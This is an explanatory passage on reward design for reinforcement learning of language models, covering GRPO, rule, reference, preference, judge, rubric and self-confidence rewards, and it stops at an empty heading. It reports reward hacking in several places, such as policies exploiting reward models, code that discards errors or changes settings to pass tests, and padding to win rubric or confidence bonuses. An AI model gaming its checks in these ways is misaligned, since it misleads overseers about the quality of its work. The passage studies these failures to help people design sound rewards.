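# Rewarding hard-to-verify qualities in reinforcement learning for language models

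## How a score trains a language model, and what makes a quality hard to verify

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by scoring what it does and making high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers of large language models use it late in training, when the model can already produce fluent text. The model writes its own answers, a program or a second model scores them, and an optimizer adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its output) to make high-scoring answers more probable. The method has worked best where a computer can score answers reliably, as with a sum or a piece of code. There is no such check for much of what people want from a language model, such as a good story, a sound research report, or a clear and safe medical explanation.

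As a running example, suppose a patient writes to a medical assistant, "My chest has felt tight since this morning. What should I do?" *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (Ahmadi, Masnadi Khiabani and colleagues, 2026) illustrates its training data with a similar question about what to do when someone has chest pain. In its illustration, an answer earns two points for advising immediate emergency evaluation, two for mentioning emergency services and one for naming the symptoms that raise the urgency, and it loses two points for unsafe advice on medicines.

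### From prompt to update

Researchers call the model being trained the policy, and they call each complete response sampled from it a rollout. Each round of training begins with a batch of prompts. The policy generates several rollouts for each prompt, and each rollout receives a score, called the reward. An algorithm turns the scores into advantages, which the optimizer uses to update the policy. The next round samples new rollouts from the updated policy.

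The advantage is the step that needs explaining. A score of 0.5 means little alone, because 0.5 may be excellent on a hard prompt and poor on an easy one. The algorithm therefore needs a baseline. An older method, Proximal Policy Optimization, gets its baseline from a second network, usually about as large as the policy, which learns to predict the reward. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, dropped that network and used the average score of the other attempts at the same prompt, along with the attempt's own. They named the result Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. For rollout *i* in a group, with reward *r* and advantage *A*:

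$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}$$

Here *G* is the number of rollouts in the group and *std* is the standard deviation, which measures how spread out the scores are. Suppose the policy answers the chest-pain question four times.

| Rollout | Score | Score minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: suggests indigestion, recommends an antacid | 0.2 | −0.3 | −1.22 |
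| B: lists ten possible causes, advises seeing a doctor soon | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| C: says to call an ambulance, gives no reason | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| D: says to call an ambulance now, names the warning signs | 0.8 | +0.3 | +1.22 |

The mean is 0.5, and the squared differences from it add up to 0.18. Dividing by three (one less than the number of rollouts) gives 0.06. The square root of that is about 0.245, which is the *sample* standard deviation. Dividing a difference of 0.3 by 0.245 gives 1.22. All later worked groups also use the sample standard deviation. Some papers use the *population* version, which divides by four instead of three and would change 1.22 to 1.41. The ranking and the signs would stay the same.

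The optimizer then raises the probability of every token (a word or a piece of one) in D and lowers the probability of every token in A. All of D's tokens share the same advantage, so a clumsy sentence in D is reinforced as much as the sentence that might save the patient. GRPO also clips the update, which removes the incentive to change a token's probability very much at once. B and C contribute nothing because both scored the group's average, even though they are very different answers and a doctor might well prefer C.

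Because advantages depend only on the differences between scores, a grader who is 0.1 too generous to all four answers changes none of them. Ahmadi and colleagues make the related point that GRPO suits settings where a relative ranking is steadier than an absolute score. But dividing by the standard deviation can magnify noise in the rewards. If the scores are 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.51, the standard deviation is 0.005, and the last rollout gets an advantage of 1.5, larger than D's, for a difference of 0.01. The policy learns from that difference even if the grader gave the extra 0.01 arbitrarily. Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*, the documentation of a widely used open-source training library, describes an option to turn off the division, with a warning that the size of the update then depends directly on the raw scale of the reward.

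### Groups with equal scores

If all four answers score 0.5, every difference from the mean is zero. *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) gives the advantage for any shared score *c* as (*c* − *c*)/(0 + ε), which is zero for every rollout. The ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The same happens when all four answers score 0 or all four score 1, so the scores don't change the policy whether the answers are all perfect or all dangerous. Only a separate penalty for drifting from a reference model, if the training objective includes one, can still change the policy, as *ExTra* (2026) shows.

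All the rollouts in a group often get the same score. When each rollout is either right or wrong and the policy succeeds with probability *p*, all *G* rollouts agree with probability *p*^*G* + (1 − *p*)^*G*. With eight rollouts, that probability is under 1% for a problem the policy solves half the time and about 66% for one it solves 95% of the time. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) applied the formula to 215,608 mathematics problems with recorded solve rates and found that 44% of groups of eight would be unanimous. The policy learns nothing from sampling and grading those groups.

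Graded scores tie less often than right-or-wrong marks, but a milder form of the problem remains. When a reward adds up points for several criteria, a criterion that every rollout satisfies adds the same amount to each score, and that amount cancels out. If all four chest-pain answers were polite, politeness would not affect the update, no matter how many points it was worth.

An advantage measures a rollout's standing within its group, so its size is not evidence of quality. Adding artificial failures to a group of perfect rollouts therefore raises their advantages without changing the answers. In *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026), eight perfect rollouts each get an advantage of 0.33 when one artificial zero is added and 0.97 when eight are added. The paper rejects adding ever more zeros because a larger advantage does not lead to better performance.

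### Rewards that a program can compute

A rule-based reward is a score that a fixed program computes, for example by comparing a number with an answer key or running code against a set of tests. Training on such scores is called reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR).

In the best-known early demonstration, *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model called R1-Zero on mathematics, coding and logic. The reward gave equal weight to accuracy and format, meaning whether the model had put its reasoning between the required tags. The model's accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

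Rules worked here for several reasons. One is that they could handle the volume of responses. R1-Zero's training used 32 questions a step, 16 rollouts a question and 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million responses. No panel of experts could mark that many, but a program can do so cheaply, and it gives the same answer the same mark each time. The rules also check only the result, and DeepSeek-AI deliberately put no constraint on the reasoning, so the policy could use any method to reach an answer. Finally, such rules are comparatively hard to cheat. DeepSeek-AI declined to use learned reward models for reasoning tasks because it had seen policies exploit them in large-scale training, a problem called reward hacking, in which the score rises without any improvement in the quality it is meant to measure.

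However, a rule-based reward scores only what its rules test. R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, but the accuracy and format rewards penalized neither problem. In the next model, DeepSeek-AI addressed the mixing by rewarding the share of words in the target language, which slightly lowered performance. Words in a given language can be counted, but the company reported that a dependable reward for writing is difficult to build. Where it had no reliable signal, it used human-annotated examples and only a few hundred steps of reinforcement learning.

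The essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* generalizes this pattern, claiming that how easily developers can train AI to do a task is "proportional" to how easily they can check the result. "Proportional" is too precise, since verifiability has no unit, but the direction fits what people observe. The Decoder's *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions*, on remarks by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, describes larger and more measurable gains in code and mathematics than in writing or consulting. Kyars's *What is RLVR?*, the preface to a reference book on the subject, calls writing "extremely unverifiable".

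A rule would fail on the chest-pain question. One of Ahmadi and colleagues' criteria is that the answer mentions calling emergency services. A program that searched for the phrase would also accept an answer that said "there is no need to call emergency services".

### Why some qualities resist checking

A better program could catch that sentence. The deeper trouble lies in the qualities themselves, and they resist checking for different reasons.

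A request for a story, unlike a sum, has many right answers. *RARE* (Tian, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studies scripts for short videos, where one request allows any number of plots and scene structures. A program cannot grade a script by comparing it with a reference script, because a script that looks nothing like the reference may be better. Training on good examples does not guarantee better scripts either. When the researchers trained a model to imitate reference scripts directly, its average score fell from 63.66 to 43.98 on a 100-point scale, although this evidence is weakened because the model appears to have overfitted (learned the examples too closely to generalize).

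Quality can also depend on meeting many requirements at once. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes a training prompt from someone with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. The grading list for this prompt has 32 separately scored criteria, including giving concrete warning signs, covering the common injuries after a collision, and avoiding a single confident diagnosis. Each is reasonable, and a grader can check each on its own. But the advice to seek emergency care must also be urgent enough without being alarmist, and it must not get lost in a long message. Every item the policy adds to satisfy one criterion makes that last requirement harder to meet. The chest-pain answer has the same problem, because rollout B might earn points for all ten of its causes while the patient stays at home.

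Experts can't always settle such matters, because they sometimes disagree. HealthBench is a set of 5,000 health conversations with grading criteria written by physicians, and part of it records physicians' verdicts on whether a response meets a criterion. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 of these verdicts and found that the physicians split on 22.5% of cases. For emergency referrals, the category closest to the chest-pain question, the figure was 25.8%. The median case had only two graders, so larger panels would presumably have split more often.

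Little of the disagreement comes from some physicians being stricter than others. The physician's identity accounted for 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, while 81.8% was specific to the case and remained unexplained. Physicians mostly agreed about clearly good and clearly bad responses and disagreed about borderline ones. This is a problem for training because an improving policy will produce many borderline responses, and GRPO magnifies small differences in score. Some of the disagreement may be avoidable, because missing context or ambiguous phrasing more than doubled the odds of a split, whereas genuine medical uncertainty had no measurable effect. But the avoidable kind explained only about 3% of the variation.

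Sometimes a decisive check exists but comes too late. *RLVR might be disproportionately bad at science*, an essay on whether AI can learn to make discoveries through RLVR, gives an example from astronomy. Copernicus put the Sun at the centre in 1543. If the Earth moves, nearby stars should shift slightly against distant ones over the year, but nobody measured that shift until 1838. Until then, a rival model in which the Sun circled the Earth and the planets circled the Sun explained the phases of Venus equally well. A reward based on the measurement would have come 295 years after the answer. In the chest-pain case, it would take days or weeks to learn whether the patient went to hospital and what the doctors found. That is still far too long, because each training step must score its rollouts before the next one begins.

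A quality like a doctor's manner also lacks the natural scale that test accuracy has, so nobody can say which of the scales in use is correct. *ResidencyRL* (2026), which trains a model in simulated consultations, grades six clinical dimensions on 26 Likert-type sub-scales, which have graded steps like those in questionnaires. The sub-scales cover skills such as building a relationship with the patient and responding to emotion, and the total reward runs from −3 to 3. HealthBench's convention has a maximum of 1, and Ahmadi and colleagues' illustration uses a handful of signed points.

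GRPO removes part of this difficulty, because stretching or shifting the whole scale doesn't change the advantages. But the spacing between scores still affects them, so two graders who rank answers identically can train different models. Suppose a second grader ranks the four chest-pain answers as before but scores them 0.2, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.8. The mean is now 0.6, and the advantages become about −1.48, 0.37, 0.37 and 0.74. GRPO now reinforces answers B and C, including B's advice to see a doctor soon, though neither answer had any effect under the first grader.

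Qualities that are hard to verify can still be rewarded. A language model can judge a response against a rubric, a list of weighted criteria. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues, 2026) calls tasks judged this way "semi-verifiable". *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of rubrics, traces their spread to the gap that mathematics-style rewards left in open-ended tasks. The rubric score is a proxy reward, a measurable number that training raises in place of the quality people want.

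### The reward and the training metrics

The optimizer updates the model to increase the reward. A training run also produces other metrics, which describe the run. The updates don't target these metrics unless someone builds them into the objective, but the metrics can still change a lot.

The simplest metric is length, the number of tokens in a response, usually averaged over a batch. R1-Zero's responses grew steadily longer during training, although its reward contained no term for length, because longer reasoning got more answers right. For the patient with chest pain, a longer answer might add a vital warning or bury one, and the two can't be told apart by length. Hugging Face's library also logs the share of responses cut off at the maximum length, which is useful alongside the average because a cut-off response may be missing its conclusion.

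Entropy measures how spread out the policy's probabilities are when it picks the next token. With two possible continuations, the entropy is 0.69 (in natural-log units) if they are equally likely and about 0.06 if their probabilities are 99% and 1%. The logged value is the average over all the tokens the policy generated. When it gets very low, the rollouts in a group become nearly identical and get similar scores, so comparing them provides little training signal. Low entropy can therefore stop a run from improving even while its average reward looks good. The library logs the share of rollouts in groups whose scores are all the same, which helps detect part of this problem.

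Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy's output probabilities have moved from those of a reference model, usually the model at the start of training. It is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical. Shao and colleagues estimate it for each token as *x* − ln *x* − 1, where *x* is the reference model's probability for the token divided by the policy's. If the reference model gave "ambulance" a probability of 0.4 and the policy now gives it 0.8, *x* is 0.5 and the estimate is about 0.19. KL divergence doesn't distinguish a move towards better advice from a move towards phrases that the grader happens to score highly.

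The objective can also include KL divergence as a penalty, with a coefficient that sets its strength. Shao and colleagues used 0.04 and DeepSeek-AI used 0.001. Hugging Face's library sets the coefficient to zero by default, and at zero it does not log KL divergence. How to interpret the KL curve also depends on the reference model. DeepSeek-AI replaced its reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps, so a low KL divergence in that run meant that the policy had moved little since the last replacement, though it could still have moved far from where it started.

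## Choosing where the reward comes from

Every rollout needs a score, which can come from seven common sources: fixed rules, a recast task that rules can score, a reference answer, a reward model trained on people's preferences, a judge model that gives one overall score, a judge model that applies a rubric, and the policy's own agreement or confidence. It makes sense to try them in roughly that order, because rules and reference answers tie the score to something outside any model's opinion, while the policy's own confidence adds no outside information. In an open-ended task, the earlier sources usually cover only part of what matters, so most designers combine several sources.

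### Rules and recast tasks

A program can check some parts of even an open-ended answer, such as whether each citation in a research report points to a real document or how many words a summary contains. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), the technical report on a reasoning model, describes rule-based rewards for instructions such as "respond in a single paragraph". Microsoft AI found these rewards harder to exploit than scores from models, and less sensitive to repeated training on the same prompts.

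A rule can only check a requirement that someone can state exactly, and it can still pass bad answers or reject good ones. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on a family of models, describes an audit that looks for both errors in coding tasks. One AI agent attempts each task four times. A second agent works out what a correct solution requires, reads the four attempts, and compares its verdicts with the test results. The tests may be incomplete if the second agent thinks a passing attempt is wrong, or too strict if it thinks a failing attempt is right. A designer could audit a citation checker in the same way.

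An accurate rule can still cause harm because of what it leaves out. When Xiaomi trained on test results alone, its policies increasingly wrote code that silently discarded errors, loosened input checks, or changed settings to suit the evaluation. These choices made the code more likely to pass the tests but harder to maintain.

If no rule fits the task, the designer can look for a similar task that a rule does fit. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) collects several examples. One project turned questions from the web about law, physics and social science into multiple-choice questions. Another rewards a policy for correctly predicting the next token of ordinary text. A third has the policy reconstruct the original input from its own output and rewards it for the quality of the reconstruction. Xiaomi adapted security research in a similar way.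 The policy must construct an input that crashes a program with a particular type of error at a particular place in the code, and a string match against the known crash report determines the reward. Xiaomi rejected a judge model because its verdicts on the same input varied between runs.

The recast task is usually narrower than the original. Xiaomi trains its models both to copy a given web page and to design an attractive new one. A program can do most of the grading for copying by comparing pixels, but Xiaomi needs judge models for design because fixed rules can't capture the range of good solutions. A policy could presumably become very good at copying pages without learning to design one. Multiple-choice tasks also reward guessing, since a policy that picks at random from four options is right a quarter of the time.

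The chest-pain question can be recast quite well. The policy could end each answer by choosing one of four labels (emergency now, doctor today, routine appointment, self-care) and receive a reward of 1 for "emergency now" and 0 for anything else. Of the four rollouts in the earlier example, C and D would score 1 and A and B would score 0, giving advantages of +0.87 and −0.87. This corrects the earlier grader's most worrying mistake, treating "see a doctor soon" as equal to "call an ambulance". But D no longer scores higher than C, so the policy learns nothing about explaining the warning signs.

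### Comparison with a reference answer

Suppose instead that a physician has written a model answer. The crudest way to use it is to count the words it shares with a response. *SoftmaxGRPO* (2026), which proposes a variant of GRPO, does this for poetry and meeting summaries. Its reward is 0.6 times an F1 score for overlap in individual words plus 0.4 times ROUGE-L, which scores the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order.

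The method takes little compute, but it fails badly when a small change in wording reverses the meaning or when different words express the same meaning. If the reference is "Call an ambulance now", then by the usual definitions "Do not call an ambulance now" gets 0.75 on the first measure and 0.8 on the second, for a reward of 0.77. "Phone emergency services immediately" shares no words with the reference, so it gets 0.

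A judge model can compare meanings instead. To train its model on factual questions, Microsoft AI prepares reference answers in advance, using search and a verification step. A judge then marks each response for correctness and confidence. Confident correct answers receive the highest reward, and confident errors receive the largest penalty. Declining to answer is neutral. A hedged correct answer receives a reduced reward, which discourages the model from hedging everything. This works when somebody can establish the facts beforehand, but the judge's own errors affect the reward.

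Another approach needs neither word counts nor a judge. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*, use the probability that the policy itself gives to the reference answer. In their method, VeriFree, the policy reads question *x* and writes its reasoning *z*. The training program then puts the reference answer *y*\* after the reasoning and computes how probable the policy finds it. If there is exactly one correct answer, this equals the average reward that an exact-match rule would have given:

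$$\mathbb{E}_{y}\big[\mathbf{1}\{y = y^*\}\big] = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x, z)\,\mathbf{1}\{y = y^*\} = \pi(y^* \mid x, z)$$

Here π is the policy's probability, and the bracketed indicator is 1 if the sampled answer *y* matches the reference and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose that, after a particular piece of reasoning, the policy would give the right answer 30% of the time. A rule that checks one sampled answer returns 1 in 30% of cases and 0 in the rest. VeriFree returns 0.3 every time, which gives the same average reward with less noise.

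The update also trains the policy to produce the reference answer, and it weights that part by the same probability. Zhou and colleagues justify this weighting with an example in which the reasoning ends at 7 apples but the correct answer is 6. A method with a fixed weight would still teach the policy to write "6" after that reasoning, while VeriFree gives the case very little weight.

On MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam, VeriFree raised the smallest model's score from 33.3% to 46.9%. Training with a separate verifier model raised it to 47.0%. Matching that score without running a verifier is a good result, but the exam has short answers with one correct option, which is the case the derivation assumes.

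The probability of a reference answer is much harder to use as a reward when the answer is long. If the policy gives each token of a 200-token answer a probability of 0.9, the probability of the whole answer is 0.9^200, which is less than one in a billion. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (2026) notes that a policy learns nothing from this reward if it initially gives the reference answer almost no probability. The paper considers the logarithm of the probability, averaged over tokens, as an alternative. In the example, that average is −0.105, and it would be the same at any length if each token still had a probability of 0.9. *RLPR* (2025) also replaces the raw likelihood with its own probability-based reward, and it discards samples whose rewards barely vary.

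All of these adjustments still assume that good answers resemble the reference. Zhou and colleagues found that one reference can be enough for reasoning questions with several valid answers, but those answers are mostly different ways of writing the same thing. As with Tian and colleagues' video scripts, two good explanations of chest pain may have little in common. A reference is therefore more useful for the short decision ("call emergency services now") than for the explanation that follows.

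### Reward models trained on people's preferences

People can often say which of two answers is better when nobody can write down why. A preference-trained reward model turns such choices into a score. Annotators read two answers to the same prompt and pick one, and a neural network learns to give the chosen answer the higher number. The standard version assumes the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians developed for paired comparisons. It gives the probability that people prefer answer *a* to answer *b* as

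$$P(a \succ b \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,a) - r(x,b)\big), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}$$

where *r* is the network's score. Training minimizes the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)\big]$$

averaged over all the comparisons, with *y*_w the answer that the annotator chose and *y*_l the one they rejected. If the network scores the two equally, the predicted probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If it scores the chosen answer one point higher, the probability is 0.73 and the loss falls to 0.31. If it has them the wrong way round by one point, the loss is 1.31.

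At the formula's best fit, the gap between two scores is the logarithm of the odds that an annotator prefers one answer to the other. This matters for safety because the gap reflects how consistently people choose, and the harm done by the worse answer counts only as far as it affects their choices. Suppose 95% of annotators prefer a neatly formatted answer to a messy one, but only 60% prefer a complete medical answer to one with a dangerous omission. The score gap is then 2.94 points for the formatting and 0.41 for the omission. Physicians would notice more omissions than lay annotators do, but they cost more and, as Borgohain and Mariathas's figures showed, they often disagree too.

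Microsoft AI trains a reward model only on human preference data. The model takes several responses together and generates a score from 1 to 5 for each. Scores for responses later in the list were noisier, so Microsoft AI runs the model once per response, rotating the list so that each response comes first once. Each response's reward is the probability that the model gives it a 5 when it comes first.

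The resulting scores were a poor guide to safety. In an audit of training rollouts, 87.8% of the responses that broke Microsoft AI's safety policies still scored 3 or more, because a response can be well written even when the model should have refused the request.

Preference models also need a lot of labels, and those labels can go out of date. As training proceeds, the policy writes answers unlike the ones the annotators compared, and the preference model's scores may not be reliable on these new answers. Microsoft AI guards against this by having annotators rate rollouts from training and testing the reward model on those rated rollouts.

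### Judge models, with and without a rubric

A judge model is a language model that grades answers by following instructions. The simplest instruction is to give the answer a mark. Grading this way needs no preference data, and the designer can change the standard by rewriting the prompt. Microsoft AI uses judges partly because changing a reward model's standard means collecting new preference data and retraining the model, which takes time.

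Chen and colleagues argue that a single overall mark, which they call a holistic judgment, collapses several qualities into a coarse signal. A designer who sees only that chest-pain answers B and C both got 0.5 can't tell that B lacked urgency and C lacked reasons.

With a rubric, the judge decides separately whether the answer meets each criterion. Plesner and colleagues give the usual formula, which comes from HealthBench:

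$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j v_j}{\sum_{j:\,w_j > 0} w_j}$$

The verdict *v* is 1 if the answer meets criterion *j* and 0 otherwise. The criterion's weight, *w*, is negative for faults. If the judge uses the criteria and weights from Ahmadi and colleagues' illustration and counts answer A's antacid advice as unsafe, the four answers score as follows.

| Rollout | Criteria met | Score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
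| A: indigestion, antacid | unsafe advice on medicines (−2) | −0.4 | −1.13 |
| B: ten causes, doctor soon | none | 0 | −0.53 |
| C: ambulance, no reason | emergency evaluation (2), emergency services (2) | 0.8 | 0.68 |
| D: ambulance, warning signs | all three good features (5) | 1.0 | 0.98 |

The rubric separates B from C and puts D first. It can do this only because someone thought of the right criteria and weighted them sensibly.

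Rubrics also have drawbacks. Microsoft AI found that judges applying them tend to push answers towards greater length and heavier styling, which it counters with both rules and its preference model. For writing style, it found that judges marking on a scale of 0, 1 or 2 (major, minor or no problems) did better than finer scales or rubrics written for each prompt. It explains that a coarse instruction lets the judge interpret the standard to suit the prompt, which gives the policy fewer fixed targets to exploit. This seems to conflict with the case for ever more detailed criteria, but both may be right for different qualities, since a medical answer must include specific things and good style mostly has no such requirements. A coarse scale does, however, produce more tied groups.

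Judging with a model also costs much more than running a rule. Using a sample of health conversations, Plesner and colleagues estimated that grading a thousand answers would cost $133.20 with Claude Opus 4.6, a leading model, checking one criterion per call, and $0.45 with Gemma 4 26B, a small open model, checking up to three. At those prices, grading 5.3 million responses, the number used in R1-Zero's training, would cost about $700,000 with Opus and $2,400 with Gemma. The choice of judge also depends on accuracy, but because of this price difference, few designers can afford to use the strongest available judge for every rollout.

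### The policy's own agreement or confidence

The last source of reward is the policy's own output, and it needs no labels, judge or annotators. One version samples several answers from the policy and rewards those that match the most common one. Others reward confidence, for example by scoring low entropy or a high probability for the policy's own text. All assume that the policy is usually right when it is consistent or confident. He et al. tested how far this assumption holds.

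They began with the mathematics of majority voting. Let *p* be the probability that the policy gives its favourite answer, and let β be the strength of a KL penalty that holds it near its current state. If training fully optimized the reward, the new probability would be

$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + (1 - p)}$$

With β = 1, an answer that starts at 40% probability would rise to 64%, then 83%, then 93%. A real update covers only part of each jump but moves in the same direction. If the most likely answer stays the same and each update raises its probability, that probability approaches 100%. The formula has no term for whether the answer is correct. He et al. call this process sharpening and extend the analysis to the confidence rewards.

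In their main experiment, the researchers trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, on about 17,000 mathematics problems. One version learned from the correct answers and another from majority votes. At first, the majority-vote version did as well as or better than the other on three competition benchmarks. Then its accuracy fell while its reward continued to rise. The researchers tried five such rewards and tuned the settings of each. Performance eventually degraded under nearly every setting, and even the most stable combination collapsed after about 1,000 steps.

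The five rewards failed in different ways. Rewarding the probability of the whole text made answers too short, because each extra token lowers that probability. The two rewards based on average entropy made the policy repeat itself, since repeated text is easy to predict. Majority voting and self-certainty, which compares the policy's next-token probabilities with a uniform distribution, degraded more slowly.

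He and colleagues trained the model separately on each of 25 problems, using one of the entropy-based rewards. In 22 cases, the model became more confident in the answer it already preferred, whether or not it was correct. In the other three, its answer changed, twice from wrong to right and once from right to wrong. The outcome seemed to depend on whether the rollout with the highest reward was usually correct.

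The method is fairly safe when the training set is small. The model stayed stable for 600 steps with 32 or 128 training problems but collapsed with 512 or more. Training on a test's 40 problems, without their answers, improved accuracy on that test and on another one. Performance on other tests improved even when the majority answer was wrong for nearly all of 32 training problems. In the view of He and colleagues, a small set changes the model locally and leaves its general behaviour alone. Their measurements of KL divergence fit that explanation, though the evidence comes from one small model doing mathematics.

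He et al. also suggest using the collapse to predict how much a model will gain from training on correct answers. Across seven models, those that lasted longer under majority-vote training before reward accuracy fell below 1% tended to gain more. The test used 5.6 times fewer tokens than training all seven on correct answers. They say it needs no correct answers, but their definition of reward accuracy compares the rewards with those the correct answers would give.

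Majority voting and confidence rewards suit open-ended tasks even less. Majority voting needs answers that a program can match, which free text rarely provides. Confidence rewards can score any text, but probability can be a poor proxy for quality. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) tested a bonus for text to which a fixed reference model assigned high probability, given only when the response also passed the rule-based checks. Average length rose from 485 to 1,677 tokens, much of it repetition, and rated quality fell from 3.98 to 1.91. Because the reference model was frozen, the policy couldn't earn the bonus by inflating its own confidence, but it could still easily earn it with predictable text that said little.

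Rewarding self-agreement could be dangerous for the patient with chest pain. If most rollouts suggest indigestion, training on that reward makes the policy suggest it more often.

### What developers report using

Recent technical reports from model developers describe mixed rewards, generally using rules where they work and models for the rest. Xiaomi grades professional office tasks against yes-or-no criteria. Code checks the criteria with definite answers, such as the values in a database, and a judge model checks open-ended content. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), from the Chinese developer StepFun, describes rules for logic, code and instruction following. A judge grades the model's research reports by marking each rubric item as satisfied, partially satisfied or unsatisfied. For other open-ended answers, a reward model compares the response with a fixed reference response.

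Microsoft AI uses a reward model trained on human preferences alongside its rules and judges. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) instead drops conventional reward models, which output a single number and need extensive human annotation. It uses rubric-guided data, and the policy itself acts as the judge. Reinforcement learning trains the policy to judge as well as to answer, which according to the report makes scoring robust with only a small, varied set of human labels.

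Using a model as its own judge is riskier than using a separate one, because the policy and the judge can share blind spots. When Plesner and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on the verdicts of its original version, it scored below its untrained baseline on health questions, even though those verdicts had agreed reasonably well with those of much stronger judges. The judge had not been trained to judge, so the result doesn't refute DeepSeek's approach, but a designer copying it should also train the judge. Xiaomi takes a middle course for its office tasks, grading them with a version of its own model from before reinforcement learning.

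Grading is a significant but not overwhelming expense. Xiaomi spent $2.6 million on reinforcement learning for its larger model, and grading accounted for 12.7% of the computing cost, or about $330,000.

### Choosing a source for the chest-pain question

A sensible design would begin with the urgency label, which is easy to check and covers the most dangerous mistake. A judge with a rubric could then grade the explanation and the advice on medicines. A preference model is worth adding if physicians have already compared many such answers, but it should never be the only safeguard.

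| Source | What it needs | How it fails | For the chest-pain answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | A requirement that someone can state exactly | The policy neglects whatever the rule omits | Use for format and length limits |
| Recast task | A nearby task with a definite answer | The policy learns a narrower skill; guessing can pay | Use: check a four-way urgency label |
| Reference answer | A trusted answer for each prompt | Good answers that differ from the reference score badly | Use for the short decision, not the explanation |
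| Preference-trained reward model | Many human comparisons, renewed as the policy changes | Polished but unsafe answers score well | Add for clarity and tone if physicians' comparisons exist |
| Judge, overall score | A capable model and a short prompt | Different faults get the same mark | Use for a first trial, or for style on a coarse scale |
| Judge with a rubric | Good criteria and weights, and a budget for judging | Answers grow longer to satisfy the list; missing criteria go unrewarded | Use as the main score for explanation and safety |
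| Agreement or confidence | A policy that is usually right when it is sure | Training sharpens wrong answers as readily as right ones | Avoid |

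## Writing the rubric

A judge that grades with a rubric can reward only what the criteria mention, which is why much of the design work goes into writing them. The writer gathers material about what a good answer contains, drafts criteria for each prompt, and splits any that combine two requirements. The writer then sets weights, adds criteria for faults, and tests the rubric on good and bad answers before training.

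### Gathering material

Chen and colleagues sort criteria by whether they are based on the task itself, the answers that models already give, or outside knowledge such as professional standards. A chest-pain rubric needs all three. The patient's question calls for an instruction, answers like B's show how a list of causes can make that instruction hard to find, and medical guidelines specify who needs an ambulance.

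HealthBench is the best-known collection of expert criteria in medicine. OpenAI built it with 262 doctors from 60 countries, and its scenarios cover 26 specialties and 49 languages, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. National Law Review's *HealthBench* reports 48,562 unique criteria across seven themes, including emergency referrals and seeking context. GPT-4.1 grades the responses, and results are also reported by accuracy, completeness, communication, use of context and instruction-following. A "Hard" subset contains 1,000 of the 5,000 conversations. The survey *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) warns that a good average on HealthBench can hide dangerous weaknesses, including unreliable performance in emergencies.

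For *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai et al., 2025), 182 professionals wrote 1,100 tasks in law and finance, each with 10 to 30 grading criteria. Independent experts who reviewed the criteria agreed with 93.9% of them. Experts agreed less about whether an answer met the criteria. When two experts graded the same answers, their Cohen's kappa was only 0.59, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

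Few training projects can hire so many experts, but documents can replace part of their work. *Autorubric* (2026) describes how AI researchers wrote rubrics for 65 research questions, with about 14 criteria per question. They extracted insights from reference materials, turned them into criteria and reviewed the result. *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning* draws its rubrics from roughly 100,000 scientific and technical documents.

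### Drafting and splitting criteria

Suppose a first draft contains the criterion "advises calling an ambulance and explains the warning signs". Rollout C, which says to call an ambulance but gives no reason, meets half of it. A judge that must answer yes or no will either credit C for an explanation it didn't give or deny it credit for the advice that matters most. Splitting the criterion in two lets the judge score the advice and the explanation separately.

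A criterion should also contain whatever the judge needs to apply it. *Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026) shows its judge only the answer and one criterion, not the question, so "gives the correct advice" would be useless. *QUBRIC* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes *constitutive* criteria, which include the content to look for, from *presupposing* ones, which leave the judge to supply it. For example, "Explains that water expands when freezing due to hydrogen bonding" is constitutive, while "Gives a scientifically accurate explanation of why water expands" is presupposing because the judge has to know the science. Across four judge models, average agreement with a reference judge (Cohen's kappa) was 0.72 on constitutive criteria and 0.61 on presupposing ones. The 0.61 figure is based on only 59 verdicts, but all four judges showed the same pattern.

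Criteria can be split too finely. A rubric that lists "recommends urgent care", "conveys urgency" and "tells the patient not to wait" would reward the same sentence three times. Akyürek and colleagues therefore forbid overlapping criteria, and Tkachenko and colleagues recommend using no more criteria than necessary, since each one adds cost and another chance for the judge to make a mistake. They also leave out any criterion that every current model would pass.

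### Weights, faults and the score

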